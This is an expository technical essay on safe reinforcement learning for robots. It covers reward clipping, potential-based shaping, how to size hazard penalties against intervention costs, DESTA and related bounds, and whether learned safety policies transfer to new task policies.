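Robot locomotion researchers often clip rewards at zero to keep them from going negative. *Shape Your Body* (2026), a method for designing robot bodies, trains its walking controllers on two rewards for following a commanded velocity, a small alive bonus and 19 penalties. If the total is below zero, the method replaces it with zero, then adds another small alive bonus that the clipping can't remove. This also removes the robot's reason to fall over. But once the total is below zero, behaving worse doesn't lower the reward any further, whereas the hand's reward keeps falling as the corrections grow.

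### What the task reward adds

Because the formula includes the task reward, the instinct network is trained directly to help with the task. If it can steer the agent safely around either side of a hazard, it gets more reward for the side that leads to the goal sooner. The hand's safety policy would instead choose whichever side needs smaller corrections.

The two choices often coincide, because the safety policy can keep the robot still only by repeatedly correcting a frozen task policy that is still pushing towards its goal, and each correction lowers its reward. Suppose a robot has two controls, for driving and turning, and a safety policy with the bounded reward at $w = 0.5$. The task policy keeps proposing full speed towards a hazard. Cancelling that takes a correction of −1 on the driving control, which leaves a reward of 0.8 per step, so holding the robot still forever gives a return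 of 80 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If ten steps of corrections of the same size take the robot round the hazard, after which it needs none, the return is about 98, so the penalty on corrections is enough by itself to make the detour better.

That reasoning fails when small corrections are enough to spoil the task, or when the task policy stops producing actions that advance it. In the arm-swinging trials, the hand's safety policy sometimes kept the lightbulb from turning. Its reward penalized the corrections that stopped the rotation, but not the lost rotation.

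Including the task reward also has drawbacks. The designer needs a task reward while training the safety policy, and the safety policy may learn habits that suit only that task. The hazard penalty must also be larger. In the instinct design, entering a hazard can bring the agent closer to its goal, so the hazard penalty must exceed the value of that progress as well as the action penalty for intervening. Without a task reward, it only has to exceed the action penalty. For the hand, a steady correction of 0.15 on every joint is penalized by about 0.011 per step at $w = 0.5$, which lowers the discounted return by about 1.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while an immediate drop lowers it by nearly 100.

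### Reward shaping and hazard penalties

Researchers often call any extra reward or penalty "reward shaping". *CBF-RL* (2025), for example, uses the term for penalties on states that approach or cross a safety boundary. In the strict sense, shaping means adding a reward that helps the agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions have this property. The designer picks a potential, $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to each step's reward

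$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, and only the ends remain:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

$G$ is the original return and $G'$ is the new one. The agent can't influence its starting state, and in a long episode $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environments.

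In the standard example of faulty reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal gives an extra 3. Moving forward and back again then gives $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating this without reaching the goal. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, the move back loses the extra 3, and the round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping.

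The instinct reward has a similar flaw. With $r_{\text{task}}$ alone, an agent can't gain reward by moving in circles, because it loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving closer. Multiplying $r_{\text{task}}$ by $(1 - hH)$ and $m$ breaks this balance, because the reward for approaching and the penalty for moving away are no longer scaled equally. An agent that approaches the goal on clear ground and moves away through a hazard gains net reward on every loop.

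Chuang and colleagues designed the reward for the hand's task policy to discourage circling. They reward reductions in the object's distance from its target instead of closeness to it, because a policy can collect a closeness reward by hovering near the target without ever reaching it. They omit the factor $\gamma$, so their reward matches the theorem only approximately.

A hazard penalty, by contrast, has to change the best policy. In the earlier example of two routes to a goal, the task reward alone favoured the short route through the hazard, and the designer wanted the agent to take the other one. Suppose the designer used a potential of −10 inside the hazard and 0 elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives a shaping reward of −9.9 for entering the hazard and 10 for leaving it one step later, which is worth 9.9 after discounting. The two cancel, so the short route is still the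 best one, however large the potential.

The theorem does not cover the reward for the hand's safety policy, because that reward replaces the task reward entirely, leaving no original best policy to preserve. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add to the task reward from methods that replace it, and applies the theorem's guarantee only to the first group.

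A potential could still be useful as an early warning alongside a hazard penalty. The hand's safety policy loses reward for a drop only after the object has fallen. A potential that decreased as the object slid away from the palm would lower the reward sooner and return it if the hand recovered its grip. The designer would have to set the potential to zero at failure, because the episode ends there and the leftover term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ would otherwise remain in the return. A potential of −10 at failure would act as an extra hazard penalty of 10, and a positive one would reward dropping the object. It is less clear whether the warning would come early enough, because Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in an apparently stable grasp could suddenly slip after a barely visible change in the fingers' motion.

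## How large should the hazard penalty and the action cost be?

Scaling every reward equally never changes the best policy, so the designer's main choice is the ratio of the hazard penalty to the action cost. That ratio determines how dangerous a situation must be before the safety policy acts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the robot is about to execute the task action, and the safety policy can replace it at a fixed cost $c$. The hazard, if it comes, arrives one step later, so its penalty is discounted once. If the correction lowers the probability of a hazard by $\Delta p$, it is worth making when

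$$\gamma \, H \, \Delta p > c$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard penalty of $H = 10$ and an action cost of $c = 0.1$, a correction that cuts the risk from 20% to 1% reduces the expected discounted penalty by $0.99 \times 10 \times 0.19 = 1.88$. This is far more than the action cost, so the safety policy intervenes. A correction that cuts the risk from 0.5% to zero reduces the penalty by only 0.05, so the policy leaves the task action unchanged.

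The break-even point is $\Delta p = c/(\gamma H)$, here about 1 percentage point. By choosing these settings, the designer accepts up to this much avoidable risk at each step, and the risk accumulates over a long episode. For example, the safety policy would leave an avoidable risk of 0.9% uncorrected at every step if removing it took a separate correction each time. After 100 such steps, the chance of at least one hazard is about 60%.

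A designer can also start from the acceptable risk over a whole episode. Keeping the chance of a hazard below 1% in an episode of 1,000 steps requires a risk threshold of about 0.001% per step, which makes $H$ about 100,000 times $c$. This assumes the worst case, in which every step's risk is just under the threshold. In most tasks, most steps carry almost no risk, so a smaller ratio is often enough.

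The one-step rule also understates the value of a correction whose effect lasts. Suppose one change of course removes a 0.5% risk at each of the next 30 steps. The saving at a single step is 0.05, which is less than the action cost, but the discounted savings over all 30 steps add up to about 1.29, many times the action cost.

### DESTA: a fixed price for taking control

DESTA, the switching design from the previous sections, turns this comparison into a learning algorithm. Mguni and colleagues call the task policy the Task Agent and the safety policy the Safety Agent. In the 2023 revision of the paper, the Safety Agent maximises

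$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-L(s_t, a_t) - c \, g_t\big)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the executed action, $L$ is the safety cost that the environment charges (the hazard signal times $H$, in the simplest case), and the gate $g_t$ is 1 when the Safety Agent has control. The Safety Agent acts deterministically, so random exploration can't push the system into a hazard at the moment when precision matters.

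Let $Q(s, a)$ be the total that the Safety Agent can expect if the system executes $a$ now and the gate operates as well as possible afterwards, leaving out the price of the present intervention. With $u$ as the task action and $v$ as the Safety Agent's proposal, the best gate opens when

$$Q(s, v) - c > Q(s, u)$$

If the two actions differ only in the risk at the next step, their $Q$ values differ by $\gamma H \Delta p$, which gives the break-even rule again.

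Mguni and colleagues proved that, for any fixed task policy, repeated updates based on this comparison converge to the value of the best possible Safety Agent. Each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. A version that learns from experience also converges, under standard assumptions. If the learner represents $Q$ as a weighted sum of fixed features, it converges to an estimate whose error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow, or about seven times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

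These theorems are about finding the best Safety Agent for a given $c$ and $L$. They don't establish that the best one is safe. With a high enough $c$, the best Safety Agent never intervenes.

The implementation also departs from the theory. The rule needs accurate $Q$ values, but learning them together with the gate was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues used SAC to train the gate as a separate policy with the same reward as the Safety Agent.

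Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA with ready-made task policies in one environment, a network of one-way routes to a goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, and each step subtracted 5. The shortest route crossed an unsafe zone, where each node had a 50% chance of incurring a safety cost of 100. The best safe route gave a total reward of 70. The ready-made policies were Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that did not account for the danger, and a policy trained with SAC on the task reward alone. With either one, the combined system learned to solve the problem safely. They report that DESTA did almost as well when it learned the task policy from scratch, so starting with a ready-made policy helped little in this environment.

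The hazard penalty and action cost made this an easy test. The action cost was 5, so the tolerated risk was about 5 percentage points, while each unsafe node carried a 50% risk. A return of 70 implies a safe route of six steps. Taking control at all six would reduce the Safety Agent's return by about 29 in total, while a single visit to an unsafe node would reduce it by 50 on average.

In the other two environments, both policies learned at the same time, so the results are only weak evidence about training with a frozen task policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a violation meant drifting too far sideways. In Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares, the hazard penalty was 10, the action cost was 0.1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, as in the break-even example. Mguni and colleagues report the results mostly as graphs, in which DESTA had a lower safety cost than standard algorithms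 and Lagrangian methods in both environments. On Frozen Lake, a map of the interventions shows the Safety Agent steering the agent right on its first move, because going down led to danger.

The action cost was 5 on the network, 0.5 in Lunar Lander and 0.1 on Frozen Lake. Mguni and colleagues don't report testing other values, so their experiments don't show how sensitive DESTA is to this choice.

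### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

The break-even rule suggests that some risks will always be too small to be worth correcting. In an environment without randomness, though, a finite penalty can be enough to make the best policy perfectly safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which this is true.

Their argument divides states into viable ones, from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, and doomed ones, from which none does. A car heading for a pedestrian is in a doomed state once it is too close for the driver to avoid a collision. Which states are viable for a safety policy depends on the corrections it can make. A residual that can change each action by only 0.1 has fewer viable states than a fallback policy with full control.

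Massiani and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. With a frozen task policy, this holds if both the policy and the physics are deterministic. The second is that a doomed state leads to failure within $T$ steps.

The proof compares an upper bound on the value of a doomed state with a lower bound on the value of a viable one. From a doomed state, the agent collects at most $T$ steps of reward before it incurs the penalty, which is multiplied by a discount factor of at least $\gamma^T$. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. From a viable state, the agent can always avoid the penalty, so the lower bound on its value does not depend on the penalty. Above some threshold, moving into a doomed state is worse than any action that keeps the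 agent viable. An optimal policy that starts in a viable state then never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty further does not change its behavior.

In discrete time, any penalty above this value is sufficient:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}} \left[ R_{\text{doomed}} \, \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

$R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward available in a doomed state. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads to a doomed state, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

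For a safety policy that pays a fixed $c$ for each intervention and loses $H$ once, at failure, most of these terms are simple. Doing nothing on the way to failure costs nothing, so $R_{\text{doomed}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are 0. Staying safe costs at most $c$ per step, so $R_{\text{stay}}$ is $-c$ and $V_{\min}$ is at least $-c/(1-\gamma)$. The condition becomes

$$H > \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T+1}}$$

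If the task policy pushes towards a cliff at every step for ever, holding it back with $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ has a total discounted cost of 10. For this to be worthwhile, $H$ has to exceed 10.1 if failure would otherwise follow immediately, 11.2 if it would take up to ten further steps, 27.6 for 100 steps and 206 for 300. The penalty of 10 in the break-even example is slightly too small even for immediate failure, because its discounted value is 9.9, so the best safety policy would let the agent fall.

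Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot that loses reward for each moment it spends on a shelf and gains reward while falling off it. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 when the fall takes as long as the agent's planning horizon, the time over which a future reward shrinks to about 37% of its value. The minimum rises to 39 if the fall takes three times as long, and to 295 if it takes five times as long. They therefore advise penalising the earliest recognisable sign that failure is certain. For a walking robot, that would mean triggering the hazard signal when it leans too far to recover, rather than when it hits the floor.

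The minimum penalty depends on the rewards as well as the delay. In another of their examples, a satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range. When the only other reward was for reaching the right orbit, a penalty of 1 was enough. When the satellite also earned reward for being near the right altitude, regardless of its speed, the minimum rose to 111 because some doomed states gave high rewards. When it instead lost reward for moving fast and using its thruster, the minimum was 136 because some viable states gave low rewards. With no reward apart from the penalty, any penalty above zero was enough.

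A safety policy with no task reward is close to that last case. Only the action cost makes its viable states unattractive, so the threshold is proportional to $c$.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, arrived at a similar bound. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a limit, $k$, on the number of steps between an unsafe action and the violation. In their version the agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and loses $C$ at every step. An unsafe action then earns at most the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $k$ steps and $-C$ from then on. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step. Safe actions are always better if

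$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{k}} - r_{\max}$$

For a safety policy with rewards between $-c$ and 0, this reduces to $C > c/\gamma^k$. Losing $C$ at every step forever is equivalent to losing $C/(1-\gamma)$ once, so the bound agrees with the one derived from *Safe Value Functions*.

The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues uses the formula to recalculate $C$ after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. When the agent reaches an unsafe state, the episode ends and the critic receives $-C/(1-\gamma)$ as the value of everything that would have followed. A safety policy hardly needs this procedure, because its designer sets the reward range and only has to estimate $k$.

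### A simpler bound, and where it fails

Both results are instances of a shorter argument that doesn't mention doomed states. Define a policy's discounted violation as the expected value of $\gamma^t$ at the step when it fails, which is 0 if it never does. Suppose that some policy never fails, and that every policy that can fail has a discounted violation of at least $\eta$. The safe policy pays at most $c$ per step, so it loses at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. Every unsafe policy loses at least $H\eta$. The safe policy is therefore better whenever

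$$H > \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}$$

With $c = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the threshold is 200. An $\eta$ of 0.05 corresponds to a failure that is certain to happen in about 300 steps, or to a 5% chance of failing immediately. In 2025, researchers proved a bound of this kind for a system with one fixed policy.

The figure of 200 is cautious because it is based on a safe policy that intervenes at every step forever. If ten interventions per episode are enough to keep the robot safe, the safe policy loses at most 1, and any $H$ above 20 is large enough.

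The argument requires unsafe policies to be unsafe by at least a margin $\eta$. Deterministic dynamics and a limit on the time to failure guarantee that margin, but randomness can remove it. Suppose one policy is perfectly safe but intervenes at every step, and another never intervenes and fails with a small constant probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The second policy's discounted violation is roughly $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this into the bound gives $H > c/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, which is the break-even rule again. At $c = 0.1$, a risk of one in a million per step would require an $H$ of about 100,000. If the environment contains states with ever smaller risks, no finite $H$ is large enough for all of them.

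In many real systems, no policy is perfectly safe. For example, a strong enough gust can knock over any walking robot. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to noisy systems in which some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. Where no such policy exists, they recommend limiting the probability of failure instead of penalizing failure, and they expect penalties to lead to worse policies.

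A penalty is a poor tool for setting such a limit. In a small example of theirs, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take a gamble that pays 1 and leads to certain failure. Its discounted risk must not exceed 0.01, and with their discount factor of 0.1 the best policy within that limit gambles 10% of the time. No penalty reliably produces that policy. The best policy always gambles if the penalty is below 10 and never gambles if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of gambling is equally good, so a learning algorithm could settle on any of them. For a safety policy, this means that the tolerated risk of $c/(\gamma H)$ is a threshold for individual decisions. Its designer can't promise a limit such as "at most 1% of episodes" without measuring the failure rate of the trained system.

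The theorems describe optimal policies, but training a neural network produces only an approximation to one. The proof in *Safe Value Functions* relies on the values of viable and doomed states being independent, so that a huge penalty lowers only the doomed ones. A neural network represents neighbouring states with the same weights, so a large penalty that lowers the values of doomed states also distorts its estimates for nearby viable ones. Massiani and colleagues left open whether any finite penalty is sufficient for approximate policies. In theory a penalty can't be too large, but they advise choosing the smallest one that works because very large ones make training harder.

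Thomas and colleagues faced the same gap. Their guarantee extends to a learned model of the environment if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent plans for the worst of them. In their experiments, they averaged over the model's predictions instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

Chuang and colleagues set the action cost to zero for the robot hand, so in theory any penalty for dropping the object was large enough. In simulation, the hand still dropped the object on 2.1% to 2.5% of its targets, depending on the object. Random pushes, sensor noise and imperfect training could each explain some of these drops, and others may have been unavoidable. A higher hazard penalty would not have removed them.

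### How the cost should grow with the correction

The rules so far assume a fixed action cost. If the cost instead grows with the size of the correction, how it grows affects the safety policy's behavior.

Suppose a correction $\delta$ between 0 and 1 lowers the probability of a hazard in proportion to $\delta$. The table gives the best correction in two states, with $H = 10$, $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ as before. A full correction lowers the probability by 0.2 percentage points in the mildly dangerous state and by 1.2 percentage points in the more dangerous one.

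| Cost of a correction $\delta$ | Full correction removes 0.2 points | Full correction removes 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $c$ if $\delta$ is not 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute: $c\,\lvert\delta\rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
| Squared: $c\,\delta^2$ | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Under a fixed or an absolute cost, the best policy does nothing until the danger passes a threshold and then corrects as far as it can. Under a squared cost, a small correction adds almost nothing to the cost, so the policy makes some adjustment at any level of danger and increases it smoothly as the danger grows. In a mildly dangerous state, however, the adjustment removes only a small part of the risk.

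In Chuang and colleagues' simulations with a rubber duck, the hand reached 80.4% of its targets with squared costs and 21.7% with absolute ones. The absolute version dropped the duck less often, on 1.3% of targets compared with 3.8%. Both versions reached a similar rate of unsafe episodes during training, but the absolute version suppressed much more of the task. The lower drop rate is a poor reason to prefer the absolute cost, because a hand that barely moves an object will seldom drop it.

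Chuang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the shape of their reward. The hand earns $1/(1 + w \times \text{cost})$ per step, which flattens out as the cost grows. Suppose the policy must spread a total correction of 1 per joint over two steps, with $w = 0.5$ and the cost averaged over the joints. Making the whole correction in one step earns a total of 1.67 with either squares or absolute values. Correcting by 0.5 in each step earns 1.78 with squares but 1.60 with absolute values, so squares favor spreading the correction out and absolute values favor one large correction. A policy that learns to override the task action strongly or not at all is more likely to interrupt a delicate finger movement.

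The result comes from one object and one form of reward. The gap might be smaller if the designer subtracted an absolute cost from the reward.

### Adjusting the cost after training

Choosing $c$ in advance is difficult because its effect on the finished system is hard to predict. If the cost is fixed during training, as in DESTA, every new value requires another training run. Chuang and colleagues avoided this by giving both the safety policy and the critic the weight $w$, which scales the cost of corrections, as an input. They drew $w$ at random between 0 and 2 in every training episode, so an operator can change how readily the finished policy intervenes by changing $w$. The hazard penalty stays the same because it comes from the discount factor.

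To choose a setting, they tested the hand on 50 targets in each of 1,024 simulated environments. Each table cell gives the percentage of targets reached at the looser tolerance, then the percentage on which the hand dropped the object.

| Setting | Knife | Lightbulb | Rubber duck | Wineglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety policy | 94.8 / 3.7 | 93.8 / 6.5 | 92.1 / 9.1 | 88.6 / 6.1 |
| $w = 2$ | 94.8 / 3.0 | 96.9 / 2.9 | 92.8 / 7.2 | 91.5 / 3.0 |
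| $w = 1$ | 94.4 / 2.6 | 97.1 / 2.5 | 92.6 / 5.9 | 91.0 / 2.6 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 94.4 / 2.5 | 97.2 / 2.4 | 91.3 / 4.5 | 91.3 / 2.5 |
| $w = 0$ | 94.3 / 2.1 | 97.3 / 2.2 | 70.4 / 2.5 | 90.1 / 2.4 |

For the knife, the lightbulb and the wineglass, the setting hardly matters. The safety policy prevents a good share of the drops even at the highest action cost, and it does little harm when the action cost is zero. With the lightbulb and the wineglass, the hand reaches more targets with the safety policy than without it, probably because each drop also means missing a target.

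Only the rubber duck shows a real trade-off between preventing drops and reaching targets. Adding the safety policy at $w = 0.5$ halves the drops and lowers the share of targets reached by less than one percentage point. Reducing $w$ from 0.5 to 0 lowers the drop rate by another two points, but the share of targets reached falls by 21 points. At the stricter tolerance of one centimetre, the loss is already clear at $w = 0.5$, where the hand reached 80.1% of targets, compared with 88.4% without the safety policy and 53.2% at $w = 0$. Chuang and colleagues chose 0.5 for the real robot as a compromise, and later raised it to 1.5 for a set of multi-step tasks without retraining anything.

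The sweep also suggests that $w$ should not be zero, since the safety policy for the duck evidently learned to interfere with the task because that was safest.

The duck's 91.3% success rate at $w = 0.5$ is higher than the 80.4% in the comparison of cost forms because it comes from a single run, the one Chuang and colleagues picked for the real robot, which had the best success rate of the three they trained. The 80.4% is the average of three runs. If both figures draw on the same three runs, the other two averaged about 75%. In that case, chance variation between training runs affected the duck's success rate more than any change of $w$ between 0.5 and 2, which moved it by only 1.5 points. The chosen run also dropped the duck slightly more often than the average, 4.5% compared with 3.8%, as one might expect of a run chosen for task success.

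## Can a safety policy protect a task policy it was not trained with?

A safety policy that works with only one task policy needs retraining whenever an engineer replaces that task policy. One that worked with any task policy would need training only once, perhaps in a simulator, and could then protect an untrained task policy as it learns a new task on real equipment.

A safety policy may fail to protect a new task policy because the frozen task policy it trained with was part of the environment in which it learned. Suppose a robot's task policy often drives towards a wall but always turns away in the last metre. The safety policy learns not to intervene there, because a correction would be penalised and prevent nothing. If an engineer then installs a task policy that does not turn away, the robot hits the wall. A new task policy may also propose actions or lead the robot into states unlike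 any the safety policy encountered in training.

### Evolving an instinct

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, began with a simple problem. The agent is a point that starts in the middle of a flat map with four no-go zones and has 20 steps to reach one of four goals. It observes its own position and its distance to the zones, but not the goal. At each step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, and a further 10 if it is in a no-go zone. The agent can tell which goal is active only from the reward, so it has to learn each goal by trial and error without entering the zones.

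The agent has a policy network and an instinct network, which stays fixed while the policy network learns. Training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent collects 2,000 steps of experience with one goal while the instinct network modifies its actions. PPO then updates the policy network, and the agent makes one attempt without random exploration. The policy network returns to its starting weights before the agent tries the next goal.

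The outer loop is a genetic algorithm, a search method that tests many candidates and makes slightly altered copies of the best ones. Each of the 480 candidates consists of an instinct network, the starting weights and noise level of a policy network, and a learning rate. A candidate's score combines its performance after learning with its penalties for violations during learning. The instinct network changes only between generations.

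Grbic and Risi then compared the best evolved system with several alternatives. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. The score is the sum of the negative distance to the goal over an episode, so an agent that never moved would get about −12.7.

| System | Violations while learning | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
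| Evolved policy, instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct, random new policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from random weights | 75.9 | −13.3 |

The evolved pair learned new goals with almost no violations. The policy evolved without an instinct was just as safe, but it usually stayed far from the goals.

Pairing an evolved instinct with a random new policy tests reuse directly. On average, the instinct roughly halved the random policy's violations, but that policy still had hundreds of times as many as the policy that had evolved with the instinct. Grbic and Risi write that the instinct can steer a random policy away from hazards by itself, which is a stronger claim than these averages support. The evolved policy had only 8.6 violations with the instinct switched off, so it was already fairly cautious. Evolution had split hazard avoidance between the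 two networks, and the instinct network could only partly protect a new policy.

Evolution also took a lot of computation. Each generation needed 480 × 4 × 2,000 steps, or 3.84 million, for a point agent on a map with four obstacles. Grbic and Risi later said they abandoned this approach because of the computation its nested loops required.

### Learning an instinct on one task

In 2021, Grbic and Risi replaced evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task where mistakes were acceptable. Training the new instinct network took about 65 million steps, the same number as in 17 generations of the genetic algorithm. They used Safety Gym, a simulator released by Ray and colleagues in 2019, in which an agent drives around a flat map. The agent senses its surroundings with rings of 16 distance sensors, one ring for each kind of object.

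In phase 1, a policy learned the "Goal" task on a map without hazards, driving to a green cylinder that moves to a new place whenever the agent reaches it. In phase 2, Grbic and Risi froze that policy, added the grid of 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct network on a reward that combines progress, hazards and intervention. The frozen policy drove straight across the zones, so the instinct network had to learn all of the avoidance itself. This makes the instinct network easier to reuse than one that depends on the task policy to avoid some hazards.

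They then discarded the phase 1 policy and trained a new, randomly initialized one on a different task, while the frozen instinct network modified the new policy's actions. In the "Buttons" task, the agent must press whichever of four buttons is highlighted, on a map with eight randomly placed hazards. In "Push", it must cross a grid of 20 hazards and then push a box into a cylinder on the far side.

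Two baselines without an instinct network learned the same tasks from the same reward, which included a penalty for entering hazards. One started from random weights. The other had first trained on the Goal task with hazards, so it had already learned some hazard avoidance. Each run lasted 300 rounds of 215 episodes, and Grbic and Risi repeated each experiment ten times.

On Buttons, the protected agent had a median of 608 collisions over a whole training run. The simulator counts every step inside a zone as a collision, and a run contains 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so this is about one unsafe step per 100 episodes. Grbic and Risi only plot the baselines' totals, but both were substantially higher, although the pre-trained baseline was safer than the random one. On Push, the protected agent avoided hazards almost completely, while both baselines had large spikes of collisions.

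On Buttons, the protected agent moved more carefully than the baselines and earned slightly less reward over 50 test episodes scored on the task alone. Grbic and Risi suggest that it sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked its path to the button. On Push, the median reward was similar for all three agents, though the pre-trained baseline did better in some episodes.

These results are much stronger evidence of reuse than the 2020 ablation, because the new policy started from random weights and learned a task that the instinct network had not been trained on. But they come from one simulated agent and one kind of hazard. If all ten runs used the same instinct network, the results also don't show how much instinct networks vary in quality between training runs. The collision counts exclude phase 2, when the agent collided often by design.

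The original Safety Gym benchmark reported about 25 collisions per episode for constrained algorithms on its Buttons task, but comparing that figure with Grbic and Risi's results would be unfair because they changed the environment. They used only stationary hazard zones, shortened the range of the hazard sensors and lengthened the range of the other sensors. They also gave goals and buttons separate sensors, because with a shared sensor, a policy trained to reach goals would already be able to reach buttons. In Push, they moved the box and its target out of the hazard area, which made the task easier.

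### Why hazards have to look the same

The transfer assumes, as Grbic and Risi state, that the agent observes hazards the same way in every task. Their tasks reward different things, but the agent detects hazards with the same ring of sensors in each. The hazards' positions can change, as they did on Buttons, because the instinct network responds to sensor readings rather than a memorised map.

If a new task had moving obstacles that registered on a sensor ring the instinct network doesn't read, the network would treat the area as clear. A safety policy could also block actions that a new task requires. A robot wiping a table should avoid touching a wineglass, but a robot clearing the table has to pick it up. A safety policy that learned to avoid glasses on the first task would obstruct the second, because it doesn't observe the task and so can't tell the two situations apart.

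*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that safety requirements for the same task can differ between users and places, and that changing them typically means redesigning or retraining the filter. To avoid this, its filter takes a sentence describing the constraint as input, along with the robot's observations and the task action, and a learned critic evaluates whether the action satisfies the constraint. This could handle the wineglass, because the operator could give a different instruction for each task. The method no longer depends on hazards always looking the same, but it does depend on the new sentence being close enough to those in training.

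### What a policy learns under protection

When a finished safety policy is reused, it becomes the frozen policy, and a new task policy learns in an environment that includes it. In Grbic and Risi's 2020 system, PPO updated the task policy based on the action it had proposed and ignored any changes the safety policy (the "instinct") made to that action. If a new task policy proposes driving into a hazard and the instinct stops it safely, the task policy therefore learns to treat such proposals as harmless.

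The 2021 reward penalises collisions, but a good instinct network prevents nearly all of them, so the new policy is seldom penalised and may be unable to work safely alone. One solution is to keep the protection in place permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) analyses a task policy whose actions all pass through the same safety filter during both training and operation. The paper proves that this policy can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, even if the training algorithm has no information about the filter.

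The proof covers filters that guarantee the agent never leaves the safe set, which an instinct network that permits 608 collisions does not do. The result also concerns long-run performance, so it does not rule out slow learning. It does show that a policy trained without regard to the filter need not keep proposing forbidden actions and being overridden. *Turning Safety into Competence* relies on the same arrangement and says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The task policy learns from being overridden and adopts strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions, and those strategies could fit poorly if the filter were later replaced.

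### A guide trained without a task

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the guide and student policies in 2023, trained the guide without a task policy so that it would not depend on a particular one. The guide controlled the agent alone and received no task reward, so it could have satisfied its safety limit by standing still. They therefore rewarded it for the distance it moved at each step, to teach it to travel widely without entering hazards.

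A guide that is safe in training is provably also safe in the new task under three conditions. The available actions must be the same, the new safety limit must be at least as lenient, and the guide's view of the new environment must preserve the expected hazard of every action. The guide then accumulates the same expected hazard in both tasks, so it stays within the old limit and therefore the new one. The third condition formalizes the assumption that hazards look the same in both tasks. The proof covers only the guide acting alone, not the mixture of guide and student that collects experience during learning.

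The student controls the agent at the start of each episode. At the first unsafe step, the guide takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would likely choose. The weight on this bonus rises when the student is over its safety limit and falls when it is under, so the student imitates the guide closely at first and later concentrates on the task.

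The guide intervenes only after a violation. This is acceptable here because the limit applies to the average hazard over an episode, which allows a few unsafe steps, but it would not be if the first violation broke the robot. The instinct network can act before the agent reaches a hazard, which is an advantage when a single mistake could cause serious damage.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three Safety Gym maps, with ten runs on each. The simplest map had one fixed hazard and a fixed goal, and the hardest had eight hazards in random positions. Only two methods stayed within the safety limit throughout training. One was the guide with the switching rule, and the other relied on an expert policy that had already trained on the target task, an advantage the guide did not have.

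Standard constrained algorithms trained from scratch violated the limit early in training, and on the hardest map they never became safe. Pre-training them on the guide's reward did not make them safe and sometimes made them worse. Grbic and Risi's pre-trained baseline, by contrast, kept much of its safe behavior on the new task. That baseline moved between two goal-reaching tasks, whereas these algorithms had to switch from covering distance to reaching a goal, which may have disrupted more of what they had learned.

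In further tests, when only the guide collected experience, learning was safe but the student never found the best safe policy, probably because it seldom saw the results of its own choices. When only the student collected experience, it ended up safe but violated the limit early in training. A guide trained without the distance reward was safe but covered little ground, and its students needed more experience to do well.

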